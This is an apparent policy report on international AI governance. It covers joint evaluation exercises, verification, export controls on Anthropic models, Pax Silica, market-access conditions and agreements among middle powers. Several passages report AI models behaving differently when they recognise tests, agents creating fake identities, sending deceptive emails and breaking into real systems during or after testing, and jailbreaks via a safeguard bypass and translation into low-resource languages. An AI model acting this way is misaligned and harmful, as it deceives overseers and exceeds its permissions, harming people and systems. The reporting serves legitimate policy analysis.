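In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name dropped the word "safety", as the American and British institutes had already done with theirs. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. The narrower purpose has probably made it easier for the United States to stay, since a network that only studies measurement does not tell governments what to do with the results.

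UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points on which the members have agreed. For example, evaluators should state their objective before they start, explain their methods so that others can repeat the work, and allow for different languages and cultures. None of the eight points covers which result should stop a release. Members and companies had not agreed on whether an evaluation needs a "risk model", a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to harm. The network's first guidance document, completed around its July 2026 meeting in Seoul, gives more detail on how to make results comparable. This work is useful, but nearly all of it concerns how to test, with hardly any on what counts as a pass or what anyone is required to do.

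The network has published three joint exercises. They were meant to improve methods, so the scores are not safety ratings.

| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Languages | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension and a multilingual test | 14 in the multilingual test, which only the United States ran | Institutes' scores differed by more than 5 points in mathematics and 9 in reading |
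| Feb 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | 6,000 newly translated prompts; two sets of hacking tasks | Ten | Human reviewers found errors by automated graders, especially in languages such as Telugu and Farsi |
| Third exercise, full report 2026 | Two agents and two judges, all unnamed; two more models for hacking | 156 tasks per language on fraud and leaks of sensitive information; 119 hacking tasks | Nine | Judge models disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on judge and language |

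### One model, three scores

In 2024, the AI safety institutes of the United States, Britain and Singapore gave the same public tests to the same model. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the American institute scored the model at 96.4% in mathematics, while Singapore's scored it at 89.9%. When the teams compared their code and records, they found that their software extracted answers differently and allowed the model different lengths of reasoning. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

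The reading test asked the model questions about a passage, including some that could not be answered from the passage. The American institute scored the model at 82.7, Singapore at 77.5 and Britain at 73.3, and this time debugging did not explain the differences. The American institute had the model reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. Britain gave it basic instructions and no examples, while Singapore gave it four examples.

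If this had been a test of hacking ability, and any model scoring above 80 failed, the United States would have held the model back and the other two would have cleared it, though all three had tested it carefully. Which score should count depends on the risk. Plain instructions are probably more realistic for measuring how often an ordinary user will get a wrong answer. For a dangerous ability, the higher score matters more, because an attacker will also refine the instructions. A common standard therefore has to specify how hard testers should try, as well as which test they should use.

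Testing agents leaves more room for disagreement. In the third exercise, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, gave two agents tasks such as finding a fake passport, or reading a file containing a hidden instruction to send money to a stranger. On average, one agent passed about 46% of the tasks and the other about 23%. But an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't use the tools, and failures to carry out harmless tasks were common. The pass rate wouldn't serve well as a pass mark because it doesn't separate dangerous behaviour from incompetence.

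Two other models judged the agents' behaviour, and people checked their judgements. On average, the judge models disagreed with the people on about 23% and 28% of tasks, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. When an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask for more details, people usually recorded a failure, but a judge model might record a pass because the agent had not finished. People also disagreed among themselves, for instance about whether it is acceptable to send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing their name.

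In the hacking tasks, doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes. A more capable model might have used the extra tokens, so a limit that makes little difference today could hide a dangerous ability next year. The testers also found that a setting for randomness affected only one of the two models. The full report and UK AISI's summary differ on which one, probably because somebody swapped the labels.

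Nine of the network's ten members took part in the third exercise. The United States was not listed as a participant, but the testers used an American version of one of the hacking benchmarks.

### The International AI Safety Report and the standards bodies

Shared tests help only if governments also agree on what to look for, and the International AI Safety Report is their main attempt to work that out. It reviews published research on what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work. Governments commissioned the report at Bletchley Park, and Bengio chairs it. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated the advisory panel.

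The report gives negotiators a common list of risks and an account of where scientists disagree. A government that denies one of those risks has to explain why it disagrees with experts it may have helped choose. But the report makes no policy recommendations and sets no thresholds. It also goes out of date quickly because it is annual. The February 2026 edition came out before agents escaped from OpenAI's tests that summer. The UN's Scientific Panel does similar work but can respond faster, as its brief on that incident showed.

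Formal standards bodies can go further than a scientific review because they write requirements. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, have a joint committee on AI in which American and Chinese bodies take part. Under World Trade Organization rules, members are expected to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. A standard can therefore become part of many countries' laws without a new treaty.

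ISO standards are slow to produce, usually taking about three years, and their content can also disappoint. The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001 of December 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. A certificate shows that a company has procedures for dealing with risk, but not that any particular model is safe. National agencies produce guidance faster. The network's July document builds on NIST AI 800-2, an American guide to evaluation. This suggests that one country's technical work can spread fairly easily when it is public.

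Countries could also end up with competing standards. The China-led World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July 2026, aims to help developing countries shape technical standards, according to Tehran Times' *Iran becomes a founding member of WAICO*. It is too new to tell whether it will compete with ISO's work or feed into it.

### Why a test is hard to write into an agreement

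Tests become less useful as models improve. The network knew in 2024 that models already scored near the top of its mathematics and reading tests, so those tests no longer showed which models were better. A treaty that named a particular benchmark could be obsolete before enough countries ratified it. Negotiators can avoid this by agreeing on the risk and the method, and letting a technical body replace the questions. Similarly, parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten limits on chemicals already in the treaty without ratifying it again. Governments would have to trust the technical body, though, because its choice of questions would largely determine which models fail.

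Models may also recognise a test and behave differently. Seah and colleagues noticed at least seven such cases in English alone. One agent created a fake identity and applied for a US social security number with it, then advised using such "simulations" responsibly. It apparently treated the harm as excusable because it took the situation to be a simulation. A model that behaved well during the test and badly afterwards would be more worrying. The second International AI Safety Report found that it had become more common for models to tell tests from real use.

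More realistic tests are the natural remedy, but they are riskier. The joint exercise used imitation tools so that nothing could go wrong in the real world. In July 2026 UK AISI gave models internet access during hacking tests and switched off some safeguards. Two models then took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including setting up false GitHub identities and sending deceptive emails, as Nolan reported. Testers can reduce the danger with better network controls and live monitoring, and they can read an agent's reasoning as well as its answers. They will still need to watch models after release, because no test can rule out that a model behaved well only because it was being tested.

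Publishing results in full can help people who want to cause harm. According to UK AISI, Canada's safety institute argues for as much openness as possible with "selective disclosure", in which evaluators would explain their purpose and methods but withhold dangerous datasets and ways around safeguards. This seems about right for most work. It is harder to apply to a pass mark, because companies and other governments need to know what the mark is, and knowing that a model just missed a threshold for biological weapons would help somebody who wants such a weapon.

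Few states have anyone to run these tests. The network has ten members, and Kenya is the only one from Africa. But a country does not need a large laboratory to contribute something. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks in the third exercise, and its experts could judge answers in Kiswahili that testers elsewhere would have missed. Countries that can't test for themselves could rely on results from several institutes, provided that those institutes publish enough to let outsiders spot a careless test. (How such countries might get testers of their own is a matter for the next section.)

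### Checking that developers keep their word

A good test proves little if a developer can run it badly, run it on the wrong model or skip it. The easiest check is to read what companies report about themselves without verifying it, as the OECD does for the Hiroshima code. The EU code goes further by requiring independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions. According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer is exempt if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or that it could not appoint a qualified evaluator. The first exception avoids unnecessary work on minor updates, but the second may be easy to meet while qualified evaluators remain scarce.

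Evaluators also need access to versions of a model with fewer safeguards or none. Testing only the finished product shows them how well its safeguards work, but not what the model could do if an attacker removed them. Developers frequently give CAISI such versions for this reason. The White House framework would keep submitted models in high-security environments, log everyone who uses them, and limit use even by the developer's own staff. This would help protect the models from theft and partly restrict companies from using unreleased models internally while the government is still testing them.

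Testers then have to know that the model on sale is the one they tested. They can compute a digital fingerprint of the model's weights during the test and compare it with a fingerprint of the released version. If anyone has altered the weights, the two will differ. But harmless changes, such as compressing a model so that it costs less to run, also change the fingerprint, and developers update their products constantly. Fingerprinting also cannot detect a model that the developer never declared.

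To find undeclared models, inspectors could monitor the large data centres where developers train them, since the chips are expensive and the electricity use is hard to hide. This would probably detect the largest projects, but it would not reveal what the chips were calculating, and it would become less useful if developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power. Employees may be able to report what this monitoring misses. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure channel that the EU's AI Office has opened for whistleblowers.

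On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of six companies signed a White House accord that calls for external auditors. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* considers this provision the most interesting part of the accord, but notes that the text doesn't identify the auditors or set technical standards for what they must test. The accord says only that the companies "believe" they "should" adopt the controls. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies would strike out both words.

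The companies also committed to placing outside experts inside their development process, where they could raise the alarm. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, traces the idea to the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency. But the agency employs its own inspectors, and states have accepted legal duties to admit them.

Inspection between rival states would be much harder than any of this. With distillation already in dispute, American officials are unlikely to admit a Chinese inspector to a laboratory with an unreleased model, and China would have similar fears. The two sides could jointly build a testing machine that reports only whether a model has passed, or use inspectors from a country both trust. These remain proposals, and each side would have to be confident that the other had not tampered with the machine or submitted a weaker model for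 testing.

### Mutual recognition or a single standard

Under mutual recognition, governments keep their own rules but accept each other's tests, so a developer doesn't have to repeat them. This could save a lot of time. If all ten members of the network each took 30 days to review a model, one after another, the reviews would take 300 days, and the model might be out of date by the end.

The danger is that developers will go to the easiest tester. In the example with a limit of 80, a developer whose model scored 82.7 in the United States would take it to Britain, get 73.3, and ask the US government to accept that result. A single standard would prevent this if everyone applied it the same way, but governments would first have to agree on all five parts. On present evidence, they would probably agree on a long list of risks without setting a pass mark.

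Chemical safety offers a compromise. Since 1981, OECD members have had to accept one another's safety data on chemicals if the laboratory followed agreed test methods and good laboratory practice. Each government still decides whether the chemical is safe enough to sell. In the terms used here, members share the test and much of the proof but keep control of the pass mark and the duty. Countries outside the OECD can also join, as India, Brazil and South Africa have done.

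AI institutes could try the same thing, starting with hacking or another risk that most of them already test for. They would need to agree on how much effort to put into drawing out a model's abilities, how much computing power to allow it, which records to keep and who inspects the testers. The network has begun work on most of these questions. The United States could keep its threshold secret and still compare British results with it, but Britain could not reproduce a result from a classified test.

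Even allies take time to trust each other's testers. The EU and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998 that was supposed to cover inspections of medicine factories. That part went largely unused until they revised it in 2017, and American regulators did not finish approving the inspectorates of all EU members until July 2019. Factories also change far more slowly than frontier models. China could eventually join a system for sharing AI test data without accepting anyone else's pass mark, but its testers have not yet taken part in any of the network's joint exercises.

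## What countries gain by joining: models, markets and testing capacity

Sharing test results would save developers some repeated work, but this is of little use to a country with no developers. In the treaty model described earlier, a burdensome agreement can still attract every state if members get a benefit that outsiders can't have. AI diplomacy has produced three candidates for such a benefit: access to the most capable American models, access to rich countries' markets, and help with the people and equipment a country needs to test AI and defend itself against it. These benefits can support a safety agreement only if countries must commit to safety measures to receive them.

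| Benefit | Who controls it | What recipients give in return | Is safety a condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models from American developers | The US government and the developers | Washington's trust, on no published criteria | For the developers, but not for recipient countries |
| Membership of Pax Silica, a US-led supply-chain group | Mainly the US State Department | Cooperation on supply chains, investment and protecting technology | No |
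| Market access under President Macron's proposal | The EU, in Europe's case | Acceptance of the Paris Call's principles | Yes |
| The UN's proposed capacity fund and centres | The UN and donors | Nothing so far | No, though the money could pay for testing |

### How foreigners lost two models in an evening

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, the company's defensive cybersecurity programme, could use it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

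The US government heard about this, and at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's law firm commentary *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). From then on, foreign nationals needed a licence to use either model, whether they were in the United States or abroad, and even if they worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

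Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the bypass was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws. The company later tested eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

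Lutnick relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June he allowed a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5. Fable 5 remained subject to the controls, and he could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

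In exchange, Anthropic committed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on release standards, and report malicious activity. It also trained a filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. Lutnick kept the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

Access therefore depended on the company meeting a safety condition, and no foreign government could have kept the models by promising anything. Although Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release, British users lost the model along with everyone else.

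### The legal form of the order

The letters show that the order was an export licence requirement, although accounts of it differ. Bloomberg published the letter of 12 June four days later, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies it as an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Lutnick's letter of 26 June fits this reading, since he wrote that for the approved organisations "a license will no longer be required". HSF Kramer's law firm commentary *License to Model* (2026) calls the order a "cease-and-desist directive", Anthropic called it a directive to suspend access, and some reports from Evian described it as a presidential order to block foreigners.

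The government required a licence that nobody had and left no time to get one. It did not ban the models or order Anthropic to shut them down, but for foreigners the effect was the same as a ban. Anthropic itself decided to cut off Americans as well, though it is hard to see what else the company could have done that evening.

The letter's legal basis looks weak. Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other is meant to keep goods from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but the letter covered every foreign person, including allies. The department had also advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is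 not an export.

The Harvard essay adds that a user abroad sees only a model's answers, not its weights. The government's best reply would be that a rival could use those answers for distillation. But the export rules already exempt compiled software from the restrictions on foreigners inside the United States, even though a determined engineer can reverse-engineer the original code. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and Lutnick lifted the controls a week later. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

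Access to American models is therefore a poor reward for joining an agreement. A single US official could end the access within hours, and a country that had changed its laws to get it would find it hard to reverse those changes.

### What became of the trusted-partners scheme

The G7 leaders met technology executives at Evian on 17 June, while both models were still switched off. They discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" outside the United States access to advanced American models, mainly for cyber defence. Reuters reported that these partners could be countries or companies. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued that safe access was in both sides' interest because Europe and America use each other's technology and their financial systems are connected. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz wanted the technology to be available to all countries.

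The proposed condition seems to have been siding with the United States against China. Diplomatic sources told The National that trusted partners could exchange innovations if Washington did not want China to catch up. There is no sign that anyone proposed requiring partner countries to test models, report incidents or take on any other safety duty.

None of the statements adopted at Evian created the scheme, and no government appears to have announced it since. The scheme lost its immediate purpose when Lutnick lifted the controls. The United States and the companies have continued to choose partners case by case. The first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were American. In early July, Anthropic was still working with the administration on a plan to add 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). The EU did not yet have access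 to Mythos and was using an OpenAI cybersecurity model.

The European Commission's spokesperson also said that EU legislation was "not up for negotiation" in a planned technology dialogue with Washington. Brussels evidently thought the Americans might ask for looser AI rules, the opposite of what a safety agreement needs. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wanted partners to help set common standards for controlling these models, so that nobody simply imposed the standards.

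Access can also shrink for countries that take safety seriously. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that Britain was initially one of only a few countries allowed to evaluate Mythos. Later in the year, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to the British institute until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release but did not get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

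A US official explained that Washington wanted to secure American systems first. That is a reasonable aim, but it means the world's most experienced foreign tester has to wait like everyone else. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear in October whether the unpublished American framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments at all.

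### Pax Silica is about supply chains

The United States has been much more successful at recruiting countries to Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals, energy and other inputs that AI depends on. Seven countries signed its declaration at the start. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from ITIF, a Washington think tank.

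The *Pax Silica Declaration*, as reproduced by the Government of Lithuania, describes trustworthy AI systems as essential to security and prosperity. Its signatories encourage partnerships on everything from minerals to frontier models, and "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the whole range of AI technology. They also promise to cooperate in protecting sensitive technology from undue outside control. The declaration doesn't mention testing models, setting capability thresholds, reporting incidents or keeping AI under human control, so a country could keep every promise in it while letting its developers release any model they liked.

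A companion text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs), instead aims for a "pro-growth regulatory environment". Thirty-five countries had signed it by August. According to New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*, Jacob Helberg, the US official who leads Pax Silica, described the approach as "AI opportunity, not AI trepidation" when India joined, and promised to resist burdensome regulation. Neither text forbids safety rules. Britain, Japan and the EU belong to the group and run their own safety programmes, but membership is not evidence that a country has such a programme.

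Countries join for investment and, in some cases, probably in the hope of better treatment from Washington. Paraguay, which has cheap hydroelectric power, joined in October 2026. Its president, Santiago Peña, promised more jobs and investment, and the US company Crusoe Energy agreed to build a data centre there with a local partner, according to ABC Color's *Paraguay se une a Pax Silica* (2026). Paraguay was also the only country to vote with the United States against the UN's Scientific Panel, though that may be a coincidence. The EU signed on 25 June, during the Fable suspension. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) gives the EU's chip supply and opportunities for European business as reasons.

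Membership does not guarantee access either. Singapore, a member from the first day, was one of ten participants that signed a further declaration in San Francisco on 15 November. The next day the US Commerce Department published a rule that requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore and four other countries, because it considers them likely smuggling routes. Chips for American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

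The San Francisco declaration contains one possible opening for testing. The signatories resolved to set up working groups, and one of the five proposed groups would cover the "security and resilience" of super intelligence, according to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). Given the rest of the text, this probably refers more to protecting AI systems and infrastructure from outsiders than to preventing the systems from harming others. Testing would not be hard to add, since six of the seven founding members also belong to the international network of government testers, but it could happen only if the United States wanted it.

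### Making safety a condition of market access

Emmanuel Macron has proposed the most direct link between safety and a material benefit, which is to make market access conditional on accepting the Paris Call's principles. The call's signatories want incident reporting, risk management, and mechanisms for shutting models down, so access would depend on safety commitments. The United States and China have not signed the call, but a large market that imposed this condition could in principle bring in their developers.

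How much Macron's proposal would add depends on who has to accept the principles. If every company that sells AI in Europe must follow them, the condition resembles the EU's AI Act, which already applies to both foreign and European providers. The proposal would then add little in Europe beyond the parts of the Paris text that go further than the law, such as shutting models down during training. It would add more if other signatories of the call set the same condition in their own markets.

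The other possibility is to require a company's home government to accept the principles before the company can sell. That would put real pressure on Washington and Beijing, but it would be much harder to defend in trade law. People mostly use AI models as an online service, and the World Trade Organization's services agreement requires members to treat services from one member no less favorably than similar services from another. If the EU admitted a Canadian model and excluded an equally safe American one because only Canada had signed the Paris Call, it would break that rule unless an exception applied.

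A dispute over shrimp shows what the exceptions allow. The United States had banned shrimp from countries without an approved programme for protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges accepted the ban's aim but ruled against how the United States applied it, partly because it kept out shrimp caught by turtle-safe methods if the boats came from an unapproved country. The United States then agreed to accept foreign programmes that worked about as well as its own, and the revised ban survived a challenge in 2001.

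By the same reasoning, the EU could probably demand that a model meet a safety standard, and let developers show that they meet it in their own way. It would struggle to justify excluding a well-tested model because of a missing government signature, or to explain why accepting some principles makes a model safer when a test could check the model itself. It might claim an exception for essential security, but WTO judges have not let governments use that exception entirely as they please. (A country that loses can still stall by appealing, because the WTO's appeal body has not had enough members to hear cases since December 2019.)

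Retaliation is a bigger problem than the law. In 2012 the EU started charging airlines, including foreign ones, for the carbon emissions of flights to and from Europe. The US Congress passed a law that let the government forbid American airlines from complying, China held up orders for Airbus aircraft, and the EU suspended the charge on long-haul flights by the end of the year. The episode still helped push governments towards a worldwide offsetting scheme in 2016, but that scheme is weaker than the European rule and was voluntary for its first years.

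Washington would have more ways to retaliate over AI. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. The June suspension showed that the US government can also withhold the models themselves. Barrett explained that trade restrictions worked for ozone because members had their own reasons to carry out the threat. But banning American models would hurt the countries threatening to do it. European leaders spent the Evian summit asking for those models, so Washington may reasonably doubt that they would ban them.

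Chinese developers pose a different difficulty because many of them release open-weight models. Europe could keep these models out of government procurement and large companies' products, but it could not stop people from running them on their own computers.

The company-based version therefore seems the only practical one. It is less exciting because much of it is already European law and it doesn't need foreign governments to join anything. But it protects Europeans, and a developer that has already built a testing programme for Europe has less reason to oppose similar rules in its home country.

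### What countries with little AI industry lack

Most countries have no frontier developer to restrain, so they can offer a safety agreement little more than their signatures, and many are asking for help. The gap between high-income and low-income countries is especially wide in computer security. The UN envoy Gill counts about 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and only six in low-income ones. There are about 25 low-income countries, so most have no team.

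Such a team receives a warning, finds the affected machines, isolates them and tells banks or hospitals what to look for. Without one, a country gains little from the incident warnings described earlier. If an AI agent broke into its tax office, a foreign government could send a good technical notice, but nobody in the country would know how to act on it.

Besides a security team, testing a model requires access to it, money for the computing power to run thousands of trials, and people who can judge the answers. Specialists who can do this work earn high salaries in a handful of cities, and a government laboratory in a poor country would have trouble keeping them.

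*Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 UN expert report, recommended two remedies: a network of UN-affiliated centres and a global fund. The centres would train officials in governing AI and give researchers access to expertise, computing power and data. The fund would collect money and equipment from governments and companies and distribute them partly through the centres. Its proposed uses include shared computing power, datasets, and tools for testing and benchmarking models. Guterres has since proposed a fund of about $3 billion.

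Divided equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, that sum comes to about $22 million each, too little to make any of them an AI power. It could pay for a good incident response team for several years, and perhaps a small testing unit, but it would buy very little of the computing power that frontier developers use. Sharing makes more sense, because one regional centre could test models for ten countries and the same team could respond to incidents in all of them.

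The UN would have only limited control of the fund, because governments and companies would first have to put money into it. Countries could spend the money on safety but would not have to, so a government could use it for farming apps and never test anything. It could also turn to China, which offers training through its own UN group and the new organisation in Shanghai, or to the United States, which offers investment through Pax Silica. With three sources of support, a developing country has little reason to accept the one that attaches demanding conditions.

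### Why tests in local languages matter

These countries can contribute local testing capacity as well as receive it, because safeguards that work in English may fail in languages that appear rarely in a model's training data. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) demonstrated this in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* by machine-translating 520 harmful requests into languages including Zulu, Hmong and Guarani, then translating the replies back. GPT-4 gave usable harmful help for 79% of the requests in at least one of these languages, compared with about 1% in English.

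GPT-4 is long out of date, and a rate measured on it cannot be applied to current models. But the method should worry rich countries. It needed only a free translation tool and no knowledge of Zulu, so an attacker in London can exploit a gap in a model's Zulu safeguards as easily as an attacker in Durban.

Translating an English test is not enough, because the dangers also differ between countries. A fraud test has to include the scams people fall for locally, such as fake messages from the mobile payment services that many Kenyans use in place of banks. Reviewers also have to know the language to catch errors like those automated graders made in the joint exercises. Developers could hire such reviewers, and some do, but a government tester can choose the risks that matter to its own citizens and publish findings the developer would rather withhold.

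### Two demands from Barbados

At Bridgetown, Mia Mottley demanded that an AI company pay if its agent breaks into a bank, and that her government get a kill switch for the models it buys. These demands are more about protection than equipment. The second seems modest because the US government had just shown, in June 2026, that it could turn off a model for the whole world, and she was asking for that power only in Barbados.

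A right to cut off a model is fairly easy to write into a contract, since the developer can close an account in seconds. A large developer might refuse Barbados, which has fewer than 300,000 people, but Caribbean governments could demand the clause together. The more serious weakness is that the clause covers only models the country has bought. An agent that attacks a bank may run on servers in another country, for a company that has never sold anything in Barbados. A government would also need a plan for the hospitals and offices that depend on the model it cuts off.

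Countries could also model an AI agreement on the Space Liability Convention of 1972, under which a state that launches a satellite must pay for any damage it causes on the ground in another country, even if nobody was careless. When a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris across northern Canada in 1978, Canada asked for about 6 million Canadian dollars and eventually received 3 million. A similar rule for AI would give the governments that host frontier developers a financial reason to supervise them, which few other proposals do. Victims would still have to prove whose agent did the damage, which is harder than identifying a satellite. The host governments would also have to agree to a rule under which only they would ever pay.

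### Whether safety rules keep the poor behind

Many people in developing countries suspect that safety rules will protect the lead of those who already have the technology. They argue that rich countries built their AI industries without such rules and would now make newcomers pay for tests and audits that only large companies can afford. They usually cite the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a warning. It let five states keep their nuclear weapons for the time being, in return for a promise to pursue disarmament and share peaceful nuclear technology. More than fifty years later, those states still have their weapons, and India has never joined because it considers the treaty discriminatory.

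The events of June 2026 make the suspicion harder to dismiss. Foreigners lost access to a commercial product after a government cited security concerns about a bypass that, according to the developer, gave attackers nothing new. A diplomat from a poor country could fairly ask what that government would use a safety standard for if it controlled one.

A well-designed rule, however, would barely affect these countries' developers. The duties discussed in the last section apply to the most capable models, not to a small model that a start-up in Nairobi adapts for farmers. The costs would fall mostly on a few American and Chinese companies. Poor countries would still get a good share of the protection, since a country without a security team suffers most when an attacker uses somebody else's model.

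I would not put the reply more strongly than that, to borrow the caution of a good negotiator, because it has two gaps.

A threshold based on computing power covers more developers every year as computing gets cheaper, so a rule that exempts developers in Nairobi today might not in 2030 unless governments keep raising the threshold or base it on dangerous abilities instead. Developers in poor countries also rely on open-weight models, which are free to download and adapt and which no foreign official can switch off. A rule against publishing the weights of the most dangerous models would be harder for these developers to accept, because they would lose free access to those models and control over them.

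Members of the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, addressed a similar complaint with money. India and China stayed out until members agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to help developing countries pay the costs of complying, and both joined within two years. Developing countries also got ten extra years to meet the main limits. Because the money was for carrying out the treaty's duties, it increased both participation and safety. The proposed AI fund has no such duties to pay for yet. If governments ever agree on limits for open-weight models, they could use the fund to give developers in poorer countries dependable access to safer alternatives, on terms that the US government could not cancel at short notice.

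## Agreements without the United States or China

Limits on open-weight models, like most other limits at the frontier, would fall mainly on American and Chinese developers. Neither government has offered to accept such limits, so other countries have started writing agreements without them. Sceptics expect little from these agreements, for roughly the following reasons:

1. American and Chinese developers build nearly all frontier models.
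2. Governments can mainly bind developers on their own soil.
3. The worst harms cross borders, so a country is not safe just because its own developers are careful.
4. Signatures from other countries therefore change little.

BetaKit raised a mild version of this doubt when Canada signed the Paris Call, the declaration France launched on 9 November 2026. The conclusion seems about right for limits on training, but it is wrong for several other things governments might agree on, because none of the premises is completely true.

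### How far the premises hold

The strongest models come from American companies, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada also build general-purpose models, but not the most capable ones. Still, frontier developers depend on other countries. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Factories in Taiwan produce most of those chips, and South Korean companies supply much of the memory used with them. Google DeepMind is based in London.

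These places could in theory supply only developers that met a safety standard, but the United States already has a say in who receives ASML's machines, because they contain American parts. The Netherlands has restricted sales to China largely because the United States urged it to. No government has proposed using this leverage on American developers, and one that tried would probably be threatening a country it relies on for defence.

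Governments can still regulate foreign companies that sell in their markets, however. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that sells a model in Europe, wherever it trained the model. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, argued that governments are losing control of companies rather than of a technology, and that a worldwide agreement would take years while companies carried on as before. He wanted the EU and the United States to enforce existing European law and existing laws against hacking, with prison terms for executives or fines in the billions.

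Spielkamp has a good point about European law, but hacking laws are a weaker tool than he suggests. The Budapest Convention of 2001, the main treaty on cybercrime, treats breaking into a computer as an offence if it is intentional. When OpenAI's agents broke into other systems in the summer of 2026, no human directed the individual steps. Prosecutors would probably need a law against carelessness instead. The AI Act also gives regulators much less power over a model that a company trains in California and uses only internally.

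The damage from harms that cross borders depends partly on the defences in the places they reach. A bank that has fixed its software may survive an attack that ruins other banks. Countries can also protect one another without help from the government where the attack began. If the same agent attacks banks in 24 countries one after another, a quick report from the first can protect the other 23.

Other countries can therefore do useful work on warnings, defence, testing of released models and rules for selling them. But they can do little about what happens before release inside American and Chinese laboratories, where developers might first lose control of a model.

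### The Call for Control

Norway and Finland launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026. It began with leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, and the total had reached 32 by late November. The first countries included Germany, Spain, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and Türkiye, but not the United States, China, Britain or France (Hindustan Times, 2026). Britain and France later signed the Paris Call.

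The leaders made three demands, in the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, which should include mandatory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
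- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

The first demand is a little odd because the leaders asked companies for "mandatory" testing, but only a government can require all companies to test, and several of the signatories lead governments. EU members already have a law on the subject. The leaders of Australia, Singapore and Kenya could have promised to propose one, but the text does not include that promise.

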